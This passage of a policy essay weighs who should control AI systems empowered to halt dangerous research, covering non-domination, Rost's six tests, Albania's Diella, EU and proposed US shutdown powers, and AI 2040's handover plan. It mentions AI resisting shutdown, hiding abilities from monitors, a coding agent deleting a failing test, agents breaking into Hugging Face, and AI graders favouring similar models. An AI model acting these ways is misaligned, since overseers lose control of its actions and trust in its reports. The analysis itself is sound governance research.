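In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes every day, but only because the master allows it. Pettit therefore defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with you arbitrarily. By this definition, an AI judge that could stop any laboratory would dominate the people subject to it if they had no effective control over it, even if every stop it ordered was wise.

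On this view, people need a realistic way to challenge decisions. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, draw on Pettit and Dahl to identify three conditions for this: people can organise, people can get information from independent sources, and power is divided. Their paper is about companies that develop AI, but the conditions suit an AI judge too. A small start-up facing a stay would need an association to help pay for its appeal, scientists outside the agency that runs the system with access to the evidence, and an appeal body separate from that agency.

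The best reply to Pettit is that laboratories can dominate people too. A team that could release a pandemic virus has enormous power over everyone else, who can do nothing to control it. Pettit wants the state to protect people from private domination as well as to avoid dominating them. His theory therefore supports giving someone the power to stop the team, provided that others can control its use.

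### The God Machine

Would it help if the system prevented only the gravest harms? Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson explored this in an extreme thought experiment in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012). Their machine can read everyone's intentions. It ignores minor wrongs such as small lies, but if someone is about to commit murder, it changes their mind without their noticing. Savulescu and Persson argue that freedom is only one value among others and that losing the freedom to do terrible things could be worth it. The bioethicist John Harris, who has debated moral enhancement with them, argues that doing right means nothing unless people are free to do wrong.

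If freedom means having few obstacles, most people in that world lose almost none of it, because they never intend to kill anyone. On Pettit's view they lose a great deal, because a machine that can rewrite murderous intentions can rewrite any others, and people's freedom to vote or worship as they like now depends on its settings.

The argument is even weaker for dangerous technology than for murder. The God Machine acts when someone is certain to commit a terrible wrong, but an AI judge would act on a probability, and the people it stopped would usually mean no harm. When danger is rare, most of its stops would be mistakes, so most of the burden would fall on people who weren't going to hurt anyone. Limiting the system to grave harms would reduce how often it interferes, but wouldn't help it identify who is dangerous.

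An AI judge would treat people better than the God Machine in one respect, because a scientist who receives a stop order knows that something has overruled her and can object. The God Machine's targets believe they changed their own minds. The computing allocator that quietly gives a project too little computing power is closer to the God Machine in this way, even though its power seems much milder.

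### People exposed to the danger

Most of these objections are made on behalf of the people whom the system stops. But when a virologist modifies a flu virus, neither the neighbours nor the people on other continents whom it might reach have agreed to the risk. If lack of consent counts against stopping the experiment, it should also count against running it.

Consent alone can't settle the matter, because somebody who hasn't agreed will bear a risk whichever way the decision goes. The work may infect strangers if it continues, and patients may die for lack of a vaccine if it stops. Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would also forbid driving. The interests of exposed people therefore justify some authority that can stop dangerous work, but they don't show that this authority should be a machine.

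These groups also differ in how well they can defend themselves. The laboratory knows it has lost something and can hire a lawyer. The people it might have infected don't know who they are, and many can't vote in the country where the laboratory is. An appeal procedure open only to the laboratory would tend to make the system too lenient, so someone should be able to challenge the system's approvals as well as its suspensions.

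Robert Nozick was generally hostile to state power, but in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he argued that society may forbid some risky activities if it compensates the people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. If an AI judge stops a laboratory for 60 days and inspectors find the project safe, the agency could pay for the wages and spoiled samples. Paying would also give the agency a reason to avoid suspending safe projects.

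The argument from consent also applies when the technology being judged is AI. Rost mentions researchers who say that developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition. If they are right, it would be just as wrong to install a superintelligent judge without that consent, even to protect people from other AIs.

### Rost's six tests

Rost, who directs an organisation that studies how to govern very advanced AI, applies six tests to what he calls "bounded superintelligent authority". The system he imagines is far more capable than any human institution at a broad range of governing tasks. A constitution limits it to a specified field, such as monitoring existential risks, and human governments keep authority over everything else. Humans can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it, and must periodically reauthorise it. He assumes that it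 at least tries to do its job. An AI system with a veto over dangerous technologies could easily fit this description.

| Test | What the arrangement needs | Human comparison | Rost's verdict on the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for its right to rule | COMPAS in the Wisconsin court | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers who can see its reasoning, demand answers and impose penalties | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
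| Corrigibility | People who can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators with a six-month term | Unsolved, but technical progress might fix it |
| Non-domination | People who can effectively contest its decisions | European Commission | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | A mandate only for what lower levels of government can't do | National parliaments' right to object to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
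| Resilience | A government that can carry on if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it persists no matter how people build the system. He considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of the six tests, though he admits that existing institutions don't pass all six perfectly.

Subsidiarity could fail if the system does well, because legislatures may keep giving it more work, each time through a proper vote. In a crisis it may act beyond its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because it succeeded. The boundaries of its field are also unclear, so a system that judges hazardous biology could soon be judging the AI models that biologists use. Rost suggests putting enforceable limits in its mandate and having an independent body rule on them. He also suggests having several AI systems with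 different objectives check one another for resilience.

He has less to offer on legitimacy. One suggestion is to confine the system to areas where people can judge it by its results. That is sensible for screening DNA orders, but it would exclude mirror bacteria and most other unprecedented dangers, because there are no results to judge.

Rost anticipates the objection that he has rigged the tests. He takes them largely from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand their rulers, and applies them to a machine that by definition exceeds human understanding. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so the tests don't fail everything. This is a fair defence, but the machine's failures on legitimacy and non-domination still follow almost directly from how he defines it. Its failures on scope and resilience are more informative because a much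 less capable system could share them.

### Do the checks fail together?

Rost claims that checks that work independently in human institutions would fail together under a superintelligence. His main comparison is with central banks. A bank may explain its reasoning badly, but its governor still has to testify before legislators, and politicians can decline to reappoint the governor. Legislators, with help from their economists, can see whether inflation is on target. Under a superintelligence, he argues, transparency, testimony and penalties would all weaken at once, because each depends on people being able to assess the system's work for themselves.

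Several checks stop more bad decisions when they are independent of each other. Suppose that three checks each catch 70 per cent of bad decisions. If they are independent, only 2.7 per cent of bad decisions get past all three. If all three depend on the same expert's opinion, 30 per cent get through. Suppose instead that nobody can assess 10 per cent of bad decisions, and that the checks are independent for the rest. Then about 12 per cent get through, and four fifths of those are ones that nobody could assess.

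The contrast with human institutions is less sharp than Rost suggests. He describes the 2008 financial crisis as a case in which several parts of the system failed together. Some checks also require little understanding of the AI system. A parliament can let the system's authority expire without knowing how it works, if the system can't prevent it. Rost accepts that penalties are the easiest part of accountability to preserve. But legislators who can't assess the system's work may end a good system after a scandal or keep a bad one because it sounds convincing.

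How much of this applies to AI systems only moderately better than people? Rost treats the intelligence gap as radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work. Current AI forecasters are about as good as the best humans on short-range questions, so the intelligence gap alone would not bring them near that point. People can read the evidence the forecasters cite, ask other experts, and compare the predictions with what happened.

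The checks on a judge of catastrophic risks could still fail together, because an auditor, a parliamentary committee and an appeal court would all lack evidence of what the stopped project would have caused. The comparison with central banks therefore makes such a judge look easier to hold to account than it would be. A central bank can be assessed against monthly inflation figures, but there is no similar count of the pandemics that a suspension may have prevented.

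Courts are a better comparison. People can check whether a judge heard both sides, applied the published law, gave reasons and treated similar cases alike, even though nobody can measure whether most judgments were correct. Other judges can then overturn the result. People could require all of this from an AI judge that is only moderately better than they are. A practical rule would be for a temporary stay to lapse if human reviewers can't follow the reasons for it. Under that rule, though, the system couldn't protect anyone for long from a danger that only it could understand.

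### What the public says

Voters could approve an AI judge through their representatives, but polls give mixed evidence about whether they would, and answers vary widely between countries. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries about cutting the number of national MPs and giving the seats to an algorithm. Among respondents, 51 per cent of Europeans and about 75 per cent of Chinese supported the idea, while about 60 per cent of Americans opposed it. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults how much of a role AI should play in various tasks. About six in ten said it should play no role in deciding how to govern the country, though about two thirds accepted at least a small role in developing new medicines.

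Most Americans answered negatively in both polls, even though the questions differed and were asked four years apart, so respondents' country may affect their answers more than the wording does. People who support an algorithm in parliament may also partly be expressing dislike of politicians. Neither question was about stopping a technology or specified whether a human could cancel the machine's decision. A better poll would describe a specific power, such as a 60-day stop that inspectors can lift, and include how often the system makes mistakes. Even strong support in such a poll would not itself give the system authority, because a poll does not have the force of law.

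### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than most countries in presenting an AI system as a holder of public power. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced Diella, an AI avatar, as a member of his new government. He promised that decisions on public contracts would move from the ministries "into the hands of Diella", making tenders "100% incorruptible", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. Awarding contracts is very different from judging dangerous technologies, but both raise the question of who is accountable for an AI system's decisions.

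The virtual minister's legal basis was thin. President Bajram Begaj issued one decree appointing Rama as prime minister and another appointing the cabinet, and both made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul those passages, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution or the law.

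The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It found that it could not review the decrees because they were instructions to one person, the prime minister, rather than general rules, and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports that the court therefore never ruled on the merits. The court did say that Diella is a software platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that nobody had appointed it to the cabinet. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the rules on who may hold office don't apply to Diella because it isn't a person.

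The court also set conditions for using AI in public administration. Technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official, and the official remains responsible for its use. Using AI requires a clear legal framework, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). So Diella's decisions, if it makes any, legally belong to the humans in charge.

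There is little sign that Diella makes any decisions. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported in February that it was technically still a chatbot, and quoted an IT expert who said there was no public evidence of it making decisions on its own. In December 2025 a special court placed senior officials of the agency that runs Diella under measures including house arrest, in an investigation that reportedly concerns rigged tenders. The allegations are unproven, but they illustrate a weakness in Rama's promise, since the people who maintain a program still have relatives they could favour even if the program has none.

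Diella also has a consent problem. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice it uses, says she agreed only to their use for a year in an assistant on the government's website, and she is seeking €1 million. A Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case proceed, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). Rama told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his government had created Diella partly to make the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported.

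Two of the constitutional judges dissented because they thought the court should have decided the merits, and that a minister has to be a human being who can answer politically and legally for decisions. The majority reached a similar position by denying that Diella was a minister. On either view, an official would have to answer for any order to stop an Albanian laboratory, even if the official had merely signed a machine's recommendation. The court did not say whether an official could let a system issue temporary stays automatically and answer for them afterwards.

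## Who would appoint the system, write its rules and overrule it?

Albania's Constitutional Court left a human official answerable for whatever a machine recommends. But stopping a technology takes several decisions, and different people could make each one. In the mirror-bacterium case, where AI is the judge, somebody has to hold each of these powers:

- choosing the system, which includes testing it and deciding when to replace it;
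- writing its criteria, meaning what counts as dangerous and how much danger justifies a stop;
- running it, which includes deciding what documents it reads;
- overriding a decision that was a mistake;
- lifting a stop that may have been right at first, because the laboratory has fixed the problem or new evidence has arrived.

Overriding a stop and lifting one both let a laboratory resume work. An override is of little use unless it comes within days, but people may need to lift a stop years later, when hardly anyone remembers the reason for it.

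Whoever runs the system can determine the outcome of a case without changing any rules, by choosing which documents the system receives. If the operator leaves out the minutes in which the safety committee explained its precautions, the system may stop a project that it would otherwise have cleared.

### Why the criteria may matter more than the machine

Suppose the university is choosing between two AI systems. One estimates a 2 per cent chance that a project on mirror ribosomes is dangerous, and the other estimates 3 per cent. With the figures used earlier, the stopping rule bans a project only if that chance is above 17 per cent, so the project continues whichever system the university buys. If the people who write the criteria raise the harm figure from 1,000 to 20,000, the threshold falls to 1 per cent and both systems ban the project. In this example, a civil servant who can edit the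 harm figure has more influence over the result than the university has by choosing between the systems.

The choice of AI system matters more when rival systems give widely different estimates, as human experts and superforecasters do for engineered pathogens. It also matters more when the criteria are vague. If the rule is to stop "unacceptable" research, the system's training largely determines what counts as unacceptable, so its developer gains much of the power to write the criteria.

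### Who can stop an AI model now?

Current control over AI models shows how these five powers are divided in practice, although in this case humans are judging AI. Where no law restricts it, a developer holds nearly all five powers over its own models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did during their pauses in 2026.

The European Union has gone furthest in giving some of these powers to a public body. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

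The Act divides the powers fairly well. The European Parliament and the member states wrote the main criteria, though the Commission can change the amount of training computation above which the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model but cannot stop one. The EU's courts can overturn the Commission's decisions. But a developer whose model is withdrawn from Europe can still train the next one in California.

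The United States has no equivalent law, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful AI model after a "covered incident". Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9917. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would have to build the shutdown mechanism and carry out the order, so officials could not shut down the model directly.

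An incident is covered if the model resists a lawful instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage through conduct nobody intended, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last condition is so broad that, read literally, it would cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished.

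The secretary, who would issue the orders, would also have considerable power over who can receive them. The bill initially covers models whose development used over $100 million of computing power, and companies that sell access to these models and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

The bill is also narrow because the secretary could act only after an incident. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, supports the bill by citing the government's June order against Claude Fable 5, which he calls an improvised use of "a blunt trade instrument" without defined risk thresholds. Yet that case is hard to fit into his bill. Amazon's researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, but nobody reported deaths, large losses or a model resisting shutdown, so officials who wanted to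 act might still have had to improvise even if the bill had been law.

The bill also might not cover the incident that made it famous, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. The government could argue that the exclusion ended once the agents left the test environment, but OpenAI could argue that the test was still running.

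A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for orders and no procedure for lifting them. So one official would write part of the criteria, order the stop, hear the first appeal and largely control when the stop ended.

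Critics have mostly raised other concerns. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) raises concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. That seems unfair, because the printed draft is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in the article, makes a better point in warning of "a false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and then stop trying. He also doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to help.

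In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, by then the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't, the bill lapses in January and somebody has to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) also report that a group of business leaders has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The idea could well return in some form. But in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when.

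For now, American developers have mainly made promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Anthropic has separately pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI has promised to match that pledge, according to the news agency ANI (September 2026). Such evaluators could learn things that a regulator would not find in a written report. But a company can withdraw access it gave voluntarily, and access alone does not let evaluators stop anything.

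### Comparing the candidates

Any of these bodies, or several others, could hold powers over an AI judge. They differ in what they know, what they stand to gain, how far their orders reach and who can hold them to account.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Interest | Reach | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows its own system best | Loses sales when it stops | Its own models and services | Owners, customers and, after harm, courts |
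| National regulator | Depends on what companies disclose | Fears blame for disasters, and may favour domestic firms | One country or market | Courts and parliament |
| US-China arrangement | Could inspect each other's data centres | Each side wants the lead | Most advanced AI | Their own governments, but no other country |
| International body | Depends on what members share | Powerful members pull in different directions | Every member, in theory | Governments, but hardly any voters |
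| Citizens' assembly | Learns from witnesses | Few members have money at stake | None, unless a government adopts its advice | Publishes its reasons but never faces re-election |

Regulators may not be neutral. The US Commerce Department, which suspended Fable 5, also decides which AI chips American companies may sell to China. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced the department's decisions. The suspicion may prove groundless, but anyone who appoints an AI judge would face the same kind of question.

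Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can check nuclear sites and report what they find, but they cannot close a plant. In July 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment within a month. Iran continued, and the Council imposed sanctions. A determined government might also ignore the rulings of an AI judge that answered to a similar body, however good those rulings were.

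Citizens' assemblies would be a poor choice for running the system, since their members meet only occasionally and cannot respond to an urgent alarm. But they could help write the criteria. The Cambridge residents who studied recombinant DNA in 1976 mostly had to judge how much risk their neighbours should bear for someone else's research, and writing the system's criteria takes the same kind of judgement.

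No candidate does well in every column, which is a good reason to split the powers. A parliament could set the weights for harm and benefit after hearing from a citizens' assembly. A technical agency could then choose and run the system, and a separate tribunal could hear appeals and decide when to lift a stop. But these bodies can blame each other when something goes wrong, so the law would have to name one official who answers for each decision.

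### MacAskill's convention

Two recent plans address who should decide when AI progress itself needs to slow down. The more modest one is a work in progress by MacAskill, who also made the argument from speed. He proposes defining in advance a threshold for the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI. A panel of leading experts would decide whether the world had crossed the threshold, guided by benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics.

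The United States would promise beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month when the panel told it to. During that month it would hold a convention to draft treaties on subjects such as AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights, if any, of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal AI models. MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions, much as it largely wrote the UN Charter.

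AI is the technology being judged in this plan, and AI systems would help delegates think but have no power to decide. MacAskill wants to wait for the threshold partly because better AI advice would be available by then and the danger would be more obvious to politicians.

The panel would hold the most important power, and the sketch does not specify who would appoint it. If the panel declared too early that the threshold had been reached, the world would lose a month of progress and people might take the next warning less seriously. Hesitating could be worse, because if technology were advancing ten times as fast as usual, 20 months' worth of ordinary progress would happen while the panel argued for two months.

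MacAskill argues that the leading country might agree to stop for a month because it would lose little if its lead is much longer than that, and because pausing would make frightened rivals less likely to steal its models or attack. He accepts that the plan could fail if the lead is only a few months, and that the country may ignore the treaties once it has overwhelming power. He hopes the treaties could include ways to enforce them.

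A month is very little time for so many treaties. The White House took 38 months to agree on rules for one kind of virus research. MacAskill answers that governments would do much of the drafting in advance, because they would know the convention was coming, and that delegates could extend the pause. Both points make the plan more plausible, but drafting in advance would also give the countries with the best-prepared drafts a large advantage before the convention began.

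### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a much more ambitious plan called *AI 2040*. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The group calls the story "a recommendation, not a prediction" and the least bad plan it knows of.

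The plan has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A country that trained a secret AI on the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

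Both countries then raise a common ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use systems at that level to work on making more advanced AI safe. Alexander argues against waiting indefinitely because arms control agreements tend to collapse, the hidden chips keep running, and cheaper computing eventually makes dangerous AI easy to train in secret.

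The plan transfers power to AI systems gradually:

| When | What AI systems do | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|
| During the 2030s | Forecast the effects of policies, do safety research and watch one another | All binding decisions; human monitors receive anything suspicious |
| Around 2040 | Take over the "sovereignty layer", such as control of nuclear weapons | Day-to-day government |
| After the handover | Judge when it is safe to build superintelligence | A consultative role in long-term plans |

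At the handover, AI systems would gain a veto over human leaders. If a president attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch for no reason, the AI in control of the missiles would refuse. Alexander argues that the remaining dangers by then would come mostly from people, while the AI systems would be fully aligned, meaning that they would reliably pursue the goals they were supposed to have. The handover date is a guess, and he makes the handover conditional on being "very certain" of that alignment.

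The next step goes further, because AI would be judging the safety of AI. In the story, AI systems start building superintelligence soon after the handover, but Alexander writes that if they said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time. That would be a 60-year suspension based on a machine's judgement. It is less drastic than Goertzel's nanny, which would rule for 200 years and be introduced before people had solved alignment, but it would require people to trust the machine just as completely.

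A handover could also come earlier. One of the plan's supplements, which assumes that people have much less time, discusses handing over to the first AI systems able to automate AI research and continuing safety work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a reader's summary, calls the explanation for choosing that point "pretty fuzzy".

Until the handover, the United States and China would hold all five powers. Other countries would get access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes these countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He expects that each country with AI would either give its systems its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The systems would then settle their conflicts through bargaining that people could not follow. In effect, the people who wrote those values before 2040 would set the criteria for all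 later decisions.

Rodriguez and Cox, who introduce an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the slow decade as a time for "keeping the whole thing reversible". Reversibility is one of the plan's best features, but it is hard to see how the plan would stay reversible after the handover. An AI that can refuse a coup leader's order to give back the missiles can also refuse the same order from a legitimate government, unless it can reliably tell the two apart.

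Much of the criticism concerns whether the deal could happen. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says that fear of a common danger does not settle who sets the capability thresholds, who inspects military sites or who keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by letting Chinese companies see American research and catch up. Friedman argues that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment. A reader of the group's announcement warns that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal might take over the AI companies. The regulator and the developer would then be the same party, with no outside inspector.

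Recent experience suggests that the chip supply is harder to control than Alexander claims. Alexander calls control easy because so few companies design and make advanced chips. Lau and colleagues describe a months-long American investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that officials suspected of smuggling. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer, yet the Commerce Department did not put it on its trade blacklist until late November 2026. Joint inspections would make smuggling harder, but an estimate as precise as 98.5 per cent deserves some suspicion.

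The handover itself deserves more attention than it has had. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted the five points that most people would discuss, beginning with slowing AI down and making a deal with China. His list has no separate entry for giving AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons.

### When anyone can act, and when anyone can veto

Plan A concentrates power in two governments. An alternative is to spread it among many judges, but whether that helps depends on how their decisions are combined.

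In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". In their example, a group of scientists accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The most optimistic scientist has in effect decided for the whole group. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge the danger, even if all of them mean well.

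AI judges could have the same problem. Suppose ten countries each have one, and each judge stops a dangerous project 80 per cent of the time. If the judgements are independent and the laboratory can move to any country that approves, the project has an 89 per cent chance of being allowed in at least one country.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts, or each can consider that others who held back may have had good reason. The group can also agree to follow a vote or a leader, even when some members think the decision is wrong.

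Vetoes reverse the problem, because now the most pessimistic judge decides. Suppose each of ten independent judges wrongly blocks a safe technology 5 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten let it through is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent. If any one of them can veto it, the technology therefore has a 40 per cent chance of being stopped by mistake. A majority vote is far less prone to this:

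| Rule for stopping | Safe technology wrongly stopped | Real danger caught |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 5% | 80% |
| Any one of 10 can stop it | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 must agree | 0.1% | 94% |
| All 5 must agree | Almost never | 33% |

If suspending a technology requires the agreement of three out of five independent judges, the panel is much less likely than a single judge to suspend a safe technology or miss a dangerous one. Three judges would have to make a mistake about the same technology to suspend it wrongly, and the panel can still catch a danger that two of its members miss.

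The best number of votes to require depends on how much harm a mistaken stop does. In the earlier example, 10 of the 10,000 projects are dangerous. Suppose a mistaken stay does 1 unit of harm, a mistaken ban 200 and a missed danger 1,000. If inspectors can settle each case during a stay, requiring two votes out of five results in about 290 units of total harm, compared with about 590 for three votes. For a permanent ban, the total is over 45,000 with two votes, about 2,900 with three and about 2,700 with four. So it should take fewer judges to pause a technology for 60 days than to ban it.

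### Judges that make the same mistakes

This arithmetic holds only if the judges' mistakes are independent, and AI models' mistakes probably aren't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

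Models from the same company or with a similar design tended to share more mistakes, but the larger, more accurate models made very similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. When Goel and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the graders favoured models similar to themselves. This adds to the worry that an AI judge would overlook its own flaws in a successor.

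These studies used test questions with known answers, and the leading models have changed since. The 60 per cent figure is also how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it can't be used directly in the voting table. Models can differ greatly in strictness, as shown by their refusal rates on protein-design tasks, but a strict model and a lenient one can still miss the same danger.

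Suppose that in half of all cases the five judges effectively share one opinion, because they learnt from the same papers, and that in the other half they judge independently. A majority would wrongly stop 2.6 per cent of safe technologies, about 22 times as many as if the judges were always independent, and would catch 87 per cent of dangers instead of 94. The total loss under the two-vote stay would rise from about 290 to 1,400. Most of that increase comes from dangers that all five judges miss together, and adding 20 more judges of the same kind would not catch those.

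This makes the power to choose the system more important. An official who appoints the two highest-scoring models may get two judges that fail on the same cases. Suppose each catches 80 per cent of dangers, but they share three quarters of their misses. If either can order a stay, together they catch 85 per cent. A second judge that caught only 70 per cent, but whose misses were independent of the first's, would raise the total to 94 per cent. That judge might be an unusual AI model or a panel of human biologists with access to different evidence. The agency could look for one by testing every candidate on the same past cases and counting the dangers they missed in common, although it would have no past cases for something as new as mirror bacteria.

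## Could the power be limited and taken back?

AI judges will make some wrong decisions, however carefully an agency chooses them. The agency can limit the damage by giving them less than a full veto and by keeping the ability to withdraw whatever power it gives them. Four designs try to give AI judges less than a full veto, and they differ mainly in what triggers a stop and what happens if people then do nothing.

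### Advice that needs an answer

The mildest design gives the AI system a right to a reply. The system sends the university its assessment of the mirror-bacterium plan, and the university has 30 days to publish a response saying what it will do and why. Work continues during that time, and the university can reject the advice, but if something later goes wrong, it can't claim it wasn't warned.

The European Union has a similar rule for its own laws. If national parliaments with a third of the allocated votes object within eight weeks that a proposal takes over something member states should decide, the European Commission must review the proposal, and can then keep, amend or withdraw it. Rost describes the first time the parliaments reached that threshold, in 2012, over a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because national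 governments didn't support it, not because the parliaments were right. A duty to answer may therefore work best on people who already have other reasons to give way, and a laboratory close to a famous result has few such reasons.

Because a public explanation can help someone repeat dangerous work, this design suits familiar dangers better than new ones.

### The thirty-day power

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contains a good model for a temporary stay, although it gives the power to a human and the technology it restricts is AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs and some AI research. A Director-General would head its technical body. If waiting would create a security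 risk, the Director-General could immediately change how much computation a training run may use, how many AI chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites, and which research is forbidden.

Such a change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the approval of an Executive Council. The council at first has only two members, the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of 15 countries that would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by majority vote. If each member independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a justified change, the change would survive more than 99 per cent of the time with 15 members and only 64 per cent of the time with two. The real gap would be smaller because allies would tend to vote together, but the final text lets a single government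 end a justified restriction. Scher and colleagues defend the small council because the two countries lead in AI and because fewer members can change the rules faster. It also seems unlikely that either country would accept an arrangement that let the other members outvote it.

The final text has two gaps that an AI version should close. The clause doesn't prevent the Director-General from making the same change again on day 31. The council can recall the Director-General, but apparently only if both countries agree. Each country also has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but it is unclear whether a country could use that veto to cancel an emergency change before the thirty days are up.

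An AI system could hold this power in much the same form, since the power covers a few named limits and expires automatically. But a model, unlike a Director-General, has no job or reputation to lose, so a named official would have to answer for the stays it ordered.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building limits into the AI agents that governments use. The agents would generally follow instructions but refuse any action that breached a treaty their governments had designated. Suppose several countries agree never to build a mirror cell, and a scientist at a state laboratory asks an agent to order the components for one. The agent compares the request with the treaty and refuses, then carries on with her other work.

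This agent judges only its own conduct. It can't stop the scientist from placing the order herself, and it doesn't decide whether mirror bacteria are dangerous, because the governments decided that when they signed. This design avoids most objections to an AI veto, but it doesn't protect against a danger that no treaty mentions.

The main attraction is that governments could trust each other's promises more. Checking compliance with an arms treaty usually means letting a rival inspect secret activities. If a government could show that its AI agents refuse forbidden instructions, its rivals might need to see less. They would still have to verify that the government actually used those agents, which would require some of the same inspections.

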